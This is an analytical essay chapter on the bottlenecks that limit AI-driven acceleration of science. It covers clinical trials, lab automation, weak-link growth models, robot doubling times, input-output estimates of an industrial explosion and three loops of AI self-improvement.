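A laboratory with good ideas still has to wait for cells to grow, and a clinical trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse. One slow step like these can limit how much a whole project speeds up. Amodei put the speed of the outside world first on his list of factors that limit what intelligence can achieve.

### The limit from the slow part

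Suppose AI cannot speed up a share $s$ of the time a project takes, but does the rest $k$ times as fast. The project as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

This never exceeds $1/s$, however large $k$ gets. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law, because Gene Amdahl made the same argument in 1967 about programs that run on several processors.

A drug programme with four years of research and six of clinical trials takes ten years. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the programme would still take 6.4 years, which is about 1.6 times as fast overall. Instant research would save only another five months.

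| Change | Research | Trials | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | – |
| Research 10 times as fast | 0.4 years | 6 years | 6.4 years | 1.6x |
| Instant research | 0 | 6 years | 6 years | 1.7x |
| Research 10 times as fast, trials halved | 0.4 years | 3 years | 3.4 years | 2.9x |
| Research 10 times as fast, one-year trials | 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 7.1x |

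Once the research is fast, shortening the trials saves far more time than speeding up the research further. The example also overstates how much time AI could save, since part of the four years of research is spent waiting for animal tests.

### More drugs at once

The $1/s$ limit applies to how long each drug takes, not to how many drugs reach patients each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 drugs enter trials every year, each stays in trials for six years, and one in ten works. Then 600 drugs are in trials at any time, and ten new drugs reach patients each year.

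If AI supplied ten times as many drug candidates of the same quality, and companies tested them all, 100 new drugs would arrive each year, but 6,000 candidates would be in trials at once. If testing each candidate takes 1,000 patients and $200 million, companies would have to recruit a million patients a year instead of 100,000, and spend $200 billion instead of $20 billion. They would also need about ten times as many trial doctors and laboratories. For a disease that only 5,000 people have, five such trials would need every patient.

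Better drug candidates would increase the number of new drugs without the extra trials that more candidates would need. If half of the drugs worked instead of a tenth, the same 100 trials a year would produce 50 new drugs instead of 10, with no extra patients.

In both cases, the first of the extra drugs would arrive 6.4 years after the AI. Only programmes that began in the first 3.6 years would finish within a decade. A decade would be too short to finish the first trials, design a better drug from the results and get it to patients. Amodei's compressed century therefore needs much shorter trials, not just more of them.

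### Weak links

Economists make a similar argument about whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a large number of tasks that are all essential. (This is Charles Jones, who introduced the ideas equation.) Jones and Tonetti call the bottlenecks "weak links". If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $a$ of the economy, output would rise by a factor of

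$$\left(\frac{1}{1-a}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $\sigma$ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and it is below 1. When $\sigma$ is 1/2, the exponent is 1 and the formula is the same as the $1/s$ limit. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, which makes the gains smaller. The table applies their formula to three cases:

| Tasks that AI does with infinite productivity | $\sigma$ = 0.3 | $\sigma$ = 0.5 | $\sigma$ = 0.75 |
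|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| Work done at a computer (one third) | 1.2x | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6x | 20x | 8,000x |

These are one-time gains if people always have to do the remaining tasks, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

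Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. If machines keep improving as they have in US private business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In this case, whether automation will ever be complete makes no visible difference for 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

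The historical estimates behind the simulation are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". They calculate from the answers that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Critics mostly object to the assumed pace of automation, not to the logic of weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. But the AI that Amodei and Forethought describe would make that decision too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that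 many people who argue from bottlenecks never say how much growth the bottleneck would still allow. Jones and Tonetti do give numbers, but for the economy as a whole, and laboratories may depend on their slowest tasks more or less than the economy does.

### How much of science is physical work

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) estimates how much AI could raise output in individual sciences, based on about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work. If AI did everything else, the study's model predicts three to four times as much output in those fields for the same budget, compared with 15 to 16 times in fields such as mathematics and computing. If current AI were widely adopted, the model predicts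 1.4 times as much output in chemistry and about twice as much in computing.

These figures are calculated, not measured. With $s$ at 40 percent, the simple formula limits the gain to 2.5 times. Anthropic's model calculates output for a given budget instead of the length of each project. It does not fully count the cost of equipment and materials, so its figures could be too high.

Scientists' own reports are consistent with a bottleneck in the laboratory. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved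 to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

A backlog of untested ideas can grow without research slowing down. If a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test eight, and now has thirty and tests ten, its backlog grows ten times as fast even though it is testing more and can choose the best ten. But the number of tests has risen by only a quarter while the number of ideas has tripled, so counting ideas would greatly exaggerate the gain.

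AI also creates new work. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 46 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Hall adds that the researchers recruited people through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

Scientists may also be using AI mainly for steps that were not slowing their research. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that more than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing. Nearly all of those surveyed still expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

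### Drugs designed with AI

AI-designed drugs have reached trials quickly, but the early results do not show that they are more likely to work. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the completed trials of AI-discovered drugs in *Drug Discovery Today*. They found that 80 to 90 percent of the drugs had succeeded in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. That is well above the usual rate. In phase 2 trials, which provide the first good evidence of whether a drug works, about 40 percent had succeeded, which is close to the industry average, though only a few drugs had got that far.

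One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, and began human trials less than 30 months after choosing the target. Phase 1 began in early 2022, but Insilico did not publish the phase 2 results until 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while patients on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, too few to settle whether the drug works.

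Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, tested a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Scans after a year hinted at a benefit, but longer follow-up did not confirm it, so a shorter trial would have given the wrong impression. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

According to Hall, by September 2026 AI had not accelerated drug discovery nearly as much as it had accelerated mathematics. The $1/s$ formula predicts this for the first few years, even if AI-designed drugs eventually prove much better, because the best ones would still be in trials.

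### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. This saves labor and lets work continue overnight, but it does not speed up the chemistry or biology. If preparing a cell culture takes an hour and growing it takes two days, a robot working around the clock can prepare 24 cultures a day instead of the eight a person could prepare in an eight-hour shift, but each culture still takes two days to grow.

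The measured results are mixed. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work. Chemists who reexamined the data concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials, partly because its software had misread the measurements. The A-Lab sped up making materials more than it sped up checking them.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, using Ginkgo's automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein outside living cells by 40 percent. This kind of problem suits automation because each test is small and quick and produces a number that software can try to improve.

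James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. More capable robots would widen the range of experiments, but they would not speed up biological processes such as aging in mice.

The best-known study of AI's effect on laboratory discovery is not usable evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT posted it in November 2024, and many people cited it. According to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the research.

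### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery from its new biology laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a group of enzymes that Claude found "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. One agent spotted the CRISPR-like repeats in the DNA by eye, according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026).

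Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed how much of this was Claude's own work. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished research that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. The Irish Times also covered the dispute in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

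The dispute affects how much credit Claude deserves, but the search was fast either way. The agents worked for about 20,000 hours in total, roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. But if the Copenhagen team had already found the same system, AI did not find anything that people had missed.

As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. Biologists will need laboratory experiments to find out, and that work will be slower than what came before. Until it is done, nobody can say whether the enzymes will prove as important as CRISPR.

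### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last two stages to take decades, as they did for electricity, even if the methods improve very quickly. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about 40 years.

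Testing is one reason for the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of software meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good results, but when independent researchers tested it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases. Nobody could have discovered this without trying it on real patients. Where mistakes can kill people, regulators and professional caution slow adoption further, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is often justified.

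*Could AI slow science?* argues that science as a whole may not benefit from AI even if individual scientists do. It warns that predictions about new technologies that seemed obvious have failed before. The Catholic Church, for instance, welcomed the printing press, expecting to print Bibles and strengthen its position.

The argument about adoption looks weaker for AI tools than for the things scientists discover with them. Nearly half of the scientists in the Google survey already used AI every day, far sooner than the history of electricity would suggest. In mathematics, AI solved famous problems without anyone reorganising the field first. But a company has to test a new drug or reactor design, get permission to sell it and build a way to produce it.

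### Better experiments and simulation

The first reply to the sceptics is that AI could make each experiment more informative. Suppose a biologist knows that one of 16 genes causes a disease. Testing them one at a time could take 15 experiments, but if each experiment can test half of the remaining genes together, four are enough. If each experiment takes six months and has to wait for the one before, testing the genes in groups cuts the time from up to seven and a half years to two.

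*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once reasoning is plentiful, scientists should choose experiments by weighing how plausible an idea is, what the test costs and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. It also gives an example of extra reasoning already leading to more experiments. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human workday, and it reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter. But those experiments run on computers, so agents can run them themselves if there are enough chips.

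There is much less evidence that AI picks better laboratory experiments. The high success rate in phase 1 suggests that AI helps chemists choose safer molecules, but the ordinary rate in phase 2 suggests that it had not yet helped much with the harder problem of predicting which drugs work. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to judge hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. If AI rarely rejects ideas, as the title suggests, it will be better at adding ideas to the backlog than at removing bad ones. TsviBT (2026), in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, lists designing new kinds of experiments among the tasks that AI like today's may speed up only a little.

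Simulation could replace some experiments. AlphaFold already saves biologists some of the work of finding protein structures in the laboratory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Aardvark Weather, an AI system that replaces the whole chain of calculations behind a weather forecast. Both systems learned from exceptionally good data. Meteorologists have decades of measurements and find out within days whether a forecast was right. Stanford HAI notes that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with strong existing data.

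The record is worse where data are scarce. In Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, a scientist describes comparing AI methods in one field with the best conventional methods and finding that AI's advantage usually disappeared. The article also cites DeepMind's 2023 claim to have discovered 2.2 million crystal structures, which materials scientists called "mostly junk". A simulation of how a new drug affects a whole person would need data that mostly come from trials. Simulation can therefore reduce the number of drugs that fail in trials long before it can replace the trials.

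### Parallel trials and changed rules

The best evidence that trials can be much shorter comes from the Covid-19 pandemic and has little to do with AI. Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of their vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised it that December, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken years. Companies overlapped stages they would normally have done one after another, and built up production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators reviewed the data as they came in.

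Designing the vaccine took about 1 percent of those eleven months, so instant design would have saved almost no time. Nearly all of the time saved compared with earlier vaccines came from shortening the other steps. This supports the case for changing how trials work, but it also shows that faster thinking achieves little when nothing else changes.

Other trials sped up too. Britain's Recovery trial tested several Covid treatments at once and compared each with the same group of patients on standard care. This design needs fewer patients, since testing five drugs takes six groups instead of the ten needed for separate trials. Recovery began in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

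Covid was unusually easy to run fast trials on. It was so common that enough people caught it within months for trials to produce results, and patients recovered or died within weeks. Governments also paid for much of the work and took on much of the financial risk. Companies could not run trials this fast for thousands of drugs at once without far more money and patients.

Amodei replies that AI would design drugs effective enough for small trials to suffice. A larger effect does allow a smaller trial. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, and companies can recruit them sooner. But a larger effect does not always appear sooner, and a small trial can miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 200 people has about an 82 percent chance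 of seeing no such harm.

Changing the rules could remove some of the waiting. If two of the six years in the earlier example went on paperwork, recruitment and gaps between trials, eliminating those two years would cut the programme from 6.4 years to 4.4. Since 1992, US regulators have also been able to approve some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as a smaller tumor, before anyone knows whether the drug helps patients live longer. This can save years, but some early signs do not predict what happens to patients.

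Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would hold back AI everywhere for long, because that would take lasting global coordination and countries would have strong reasons to go ahead. A country with faster approvals could attract trials from the rest. But faster approvals would not shorten the time a disease takes to develop. A drug to prevent dementia needs years of follow-up unless researchers know an early sign that reliably predicts who will get it. AI could suggest such a sign from existing records, but researchers would still have to show that changing it with a drug prevents dementia, and the first trial to show that would be long.

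## Robots, factories and the growth of physical production

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, a thousand times as much equipment would multiply research effort by about eight, even with no extra thinking. An industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, could supply that equipment.

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the argument in Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Factories can double physical capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) in weeks or months, but nobody can produce workers that fast, and extra machines are of little use without workers. Growth has therefore depended mainly on new ideas. If machines could replace almost all workers, Hanson argues, the economy might double every month or so. Economists call this an AK model, because output is a constant $A$ times the stock of capital $K$.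 If the economy reinvests a share $s$ of its output and a fraction $\delta$ of its capital wears out each year, then

$$\text{growth rate of capital} = sA - \delta$$

More capital does not lower this rate, so growth stays exponential without any new ideas.

### People directed by AI

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth of physical production into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robot factories build more robot factories, and finally extremely small machines do the manufacturing.

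AI could direct people before robots are any good, because this takes only better thinking. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch what they do and advise them as they work. AI could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
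| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People whose office work AI has taken over switch to physical work |

The factors multiply to 12, which the note rounds to 10. They probably overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they hire good workers and own good machines. Twice as many workers also produce less than twice as much if they have to share the same machines. If the factors were 1.5, 1.7 and 1.5, output would rise only about fourfold. Even a fourfold rise would take far more steel and electricity, and better advice can help workers produce more of these only up to a point.

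### Robot factories and the robot doubling time

Once people are working about as well as they can, more output requires machines that replace them. These machines could reproduce themselves if a group of factories could together make every part of every machine they use, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because most existing equipment is built for human bodies, but specialised machines would probably replace them.

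Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of this stage by the robot doubling time, the time it takes to double the number of robots and other machines that do physical work. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. They estimate how long a doubling would take with today's hardware if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

The main estimate compares the value that factories add with the value of their capital. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value took the form of new capital, the stock would double in about two years, or about 17 months if new factories started producing at once and nothing wore out. The calculation leaves out the cost of labor, but robots could work day and night, and AI might run the factories well enough to cut the time by a factor of two to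 four. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

Their other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But a doubling would take longer than that, because the $100,000 price is for a robot made in an existing factory. Allowing for new factories raises the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human thinking from the robot's price lowers it to about one year.

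The payback time is weaker evidence than the comparison of output and capital, because wages for physical work would fall as robots became common, and later robots would take longer to earn back their cost. The note's appendix also ends with a more cautious figure of "a few years". According to the appendix, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. One year is therefore near the fast end of the note's evidence.

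### Learning by production

The doubling time would shorten if robots became cheaper to make. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the labor needed to build an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time total production doubled. Many products have followed a similar pattern, now known as Wright's law. If costs halve after every $n$ doublings of total production $Q$, the cost of one unit is

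$$C = C_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-1/n}$$

where $C_0$ is the cost when total production was $Q_0$. When machines cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves.

There are no reliable data on $n$ for robots. Estimates for other industries range from 1 to 2.5 for hardware and from 1 to 10 for chemicals. For the economy as a whole, $n$ is about 3. Computer chips are an outlier at 0.2. Davidson and Hadshar expect a value between 1 and 5 for robots. The table shows how long ten doublings would take, which would multiply output by about 1,000:

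| Doublings needed to halve costs | Total time if the first doubling takes 1 year | Total time if the first doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years |

In the 5.4-year case, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and the tenth takes six weeks.

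Learning might not keep up with such fast production. In past data, production and research spending usually both grew over time, so it is hard to tell whether production, research or the passage of time lowered costs. If engineers need a year to find out why a motor fails, building ten times as many motors that year will not make them ten times cheaper. Some estimates of $n$ are also based on research spending instead of production, so they apply only if spending on robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does.

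Even with no learning, robots could keep multiplying at a constant rate. On a fixed stock of chips, however, each increase in the number of AI researchers requires a new improvement in the software. This helps explain why, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an episode of the podcast Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill consider the feedback loop stronger in industry than in software.

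### The fastest possible doubling

With costs halving every three doublings, the equation gives infinite output after six years, so the doubling time must stop shrinking at some point. Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a limit. Some bacteria double within hours but may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. They conclude that robot doublings could eventually take days or weeks.

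Machines that double this fast would probably have to be very small, because smaller objects have more surface for their volume and can take in materials faster for their size. This is the idea behind the nanotechnology stage, in which tiny machines would build a wide range of structures. Living cells show that small things can copy themselves quickly, but each kind of cell makes only a narrow range of products, and nobody has shown how to make tiny machines that could build a tractor.

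Robots might also run out of energy before their numbers could double that fast. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power $10^{14}$ humanoid robots, if each used as little energy as a human body. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids had ever been made when they wrote, so there was room for about 30 doublings. If costs halved every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to less than nine hours.

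The calculation is much less favorable for industry as a whole, which is already large. Five percent of sunlight is only about 500 times the world's current energy use, or nine doublings. If factories, mines and power stations improved at the same rate, nine doublings would cut the doubling time from a year to about six weeks. Better energy efficiency would allow more doublings. The note acknowledges that other equipment could become the bottleneck if its costs fell more slowly than those of robots.

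### An estimate from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses more detailed data and assumes no new technology. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he supposes that AI can do all the work people do, including controlling machines, and asks how fast a fully automated economy could grow using American industry's 2017 production methods.

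Binder's data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The US government's tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each one has. A standard way to calculate growth from such data is

$$x = Ux + gBx$$

Here $x$ is a list of how much each industry produces in a year. $U$ is a table of what the industries use up for each unit they produce, including replacements for worn-out machines. $B$ is a table of the equipment and buildings they need for each unit, and $g$ is the growth rate. In the equation, each industry produces just enough to replace what all the industries use up and to expand their equipment by $g$, with nothing left for consumers. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest growth rate such an economy can sustain.

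The calculation is simple for a single industry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each dollar of yearly output requires 70 cents' worth of equipment and uses up 50 cents' worth of materials, energy and replacement parts. The remaining 50 cents can buy new equipment, so capacity grows by 50/70, or about 71 percent a year, and doubles in just under a year. With 402 industries, growth also depends on how much equipment each industry's suppliers need, and how much those suppliers' own suppliers need.

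Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years if new factories take time to build. The result barely changes if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they would make up only a small part of total output. An economy that consumed half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of output and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there would be nobody to work in them.

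Binder's doubling time is close to Forethought's starting figure, but the two estimates are not independent. Both use US data on output and capital, and Forethought credits Binder with suggesting its main method. Binder's estimate is more convincing because it includes the mines, power stations and construction companies that factories depend on. Hanson's monthly doubling may be so much faster because it is based on how quickly factories produce equipment, whereas a growing economy also has to duplicate its slower industries.

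The forecasts diverge after the first few doublings because only Forethought's includes learning. At one doubling a year, output would be about 40 times as high after 5.4 years. If learning also halved costs every three doublings, output would be about 1,000 times as high after the same period. Binder also expects technology to improve, and says the assumption of fixed technology would fail within a few doublings.

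### The slow first years

A doubling time of one year applies only once the automated economy exists. Binder modeled the transition with a simpler version of the tables and found that total production would take several years to double, because there would be few robots at first and the machine tools needed to make more would be in short supply. Robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would compete with consumers for machines and materials.

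This affects the forecast of a century of progress in a decade. If the decade begins when AI can do the work of human researchers, equipment may hardly grow for the first few years. Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, those years would then resemble the case where equipment does not grow.

### Materials, construction and demand

Binder answers the worry about raw materials by noting that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so a tenfold rise in the price of mined materials would raise total costs by about 9 percent. Oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

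These figures show that industry could afford expensive minerals, but not that mines could open fast enough to supply them. Exploration, permits and construction often take ten years or more for a new mine, though AI might shorten all three. Forethought adds that resource shortages have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. But those economies grew by a few percent a year and had decades to adapt, whereas an economy that doubles every year would need ten times the resources in a little over three years.

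Construction time is a similar problem. Davidson and Hadshar note that companies have built ambitious factories in less than a year. Chip factories usually take longer, and if every robot needs a chip, a shortage would limit robot production even though chips are a small share of total output. Companies could divert chips from other uses at first, but eventually the number of robots could grow no faster than the supply of chips for them.

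Governments can also cut supply chains that cross borders. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported in July 2026 that the US had moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, although many of the robots Google's software might control are built in China. Binder's estimate assumes that every industry can get what it needs, but a country without its own motor or battery industry would have to build one first if it couldn't import the parts.

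Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder doubts that regulation could stop growth everywhere, since countries that allowed the robots would become much richer and better armed. Regulation could still cause long delays, because factories and power lines need land and permits even in countries that want them.

Some tasks might still need people. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before production needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. This assumes that most people can learn the remaining task quickly. Training enough people to repair the machines that make chips, for example, could take years.

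Demand is unlikely to limit growth early on. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubled every 20 months, reaching that level would take at least five and a half years. Further growth would depend on demand for other things, such as luxuries, weapons or research equipment.

### Robots in late 2026

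The strongest factory result is from a Google DeepMind trial at Mercedes-Benz. The trial used Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced on November 10 as Google's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that humanoid robots on production lines in Hungary and Germany picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers. Another AI model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

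The robots succeeded 96 percent of the time, but the trial was only a proof of concept. According to the Chinese news report *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), Google did not disclose how many attempts there were, how long they took or how fast the line ran. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robots, said performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real line.

A success rate of 96 percent is too low for long jobs unless the robot can correct its mistakes. If assembling a machine took 50 steps and the robot got each one right 96 percent of the time, it would finish without an error only about 13 percent of the time. To assemble 96 percent of machines without an error, it would have to get each step right about 99.9 percent of the time.

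General-purpose language models can also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten household and factory tasks using a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts at the task in new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

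GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor every time. But across all the models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. Robots that build factories would also have to handle cables, hoses and other flexible or awkward objects.

AI models are quickly getting better at controlling real robots. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports tests by the robotics company XDOF on two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts.

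Playground, which sells robot evaluations, tracks five sets of robot tests in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent over a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Language models took the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. This supports Binder's claim that AI good enough for office work will also learn to control machines. But Playground also found that robots were still slow and that most tests on real robots remained unsolved.

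None of these tests comes close to showing that robots can reproduce themselves. Robots already help make robots in some factories, such as those of the Japanese company Fanuc, but people still supply many of the parts, repair the machines and build the factories. A self-sustaining robot industry would need machines that could do all of this, as well as the mining, chipmaking and power generation behind it, for months with little help. The hours of human work needed to make one more robot, including work by suppliers, would be a better measure of progress than success on household tasks.

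## Whether software or industrial research would be automated first

In late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at leading AI companies, while the best factory robots were still learning to move metal brackets. This gap suggests that AI will take over software research long before anything physical, though some researchers expect AI to do much of the economy's ordinary work before it can do a researcher's whole job. A feedback loop that starts later could also be stronger than one that starts earlier.

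### Three feedback loops

This question involves three kinds of work. AI software research improves the algorithms, data and tools behind AI models. Chip work includes designing better chips and manufacturing more of them. Research in the rest of industry, on products such as drugs, batteries and machine tools, usually needs laboratories or test equipment.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Existing factories can then make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build more chip factories and run them.

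| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone makes AI progress speed up | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | $10^{12}$ times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | $10^{6}$ times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | $10^{5}$ times |

The chances apply once AI does all the work in a loop, and they leave out regulation and war. Davidson and colleagues call them very rough. The last column measures effective compute, which combines computing power with how efficiently the software uses it. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, the software loop has room for about 12 years of progress, the chip technology loop for about six and the chip production loop for about five.

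These limits are uncertain, especially for software. About five of the 12 factors of ten for software would bring AI level with the efficiency of human learning, and the other seven are a guess about how far AI could go beyond that. Current chip technology may allow only a hundredfold improvement. A millionfold improvement would approach Landauer's limit, a physical minimum on the energy that ordinary computing uses. The figure for chip production assumes that the energy comes from Earth. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add nine factors of ten.

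The loops can produce three types of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop, an "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion needs more chip factories as well. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would speed up at about 50 percent with software alone, 75 percent with chip technology added and 90 percent with all three. A weak software loop would therefore delay an intelligence explosion but not rule it out.

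### The case for software first

Chan and colleagues think AI may well automate AI research before most other work. The work is mostly digital, and much of it has clear measures of success, such as whether a model trains faster. AI companies also understand their own work better than they understand other fields, have records of how their staff do it, and would gain a large advantage over competitors by automating it.

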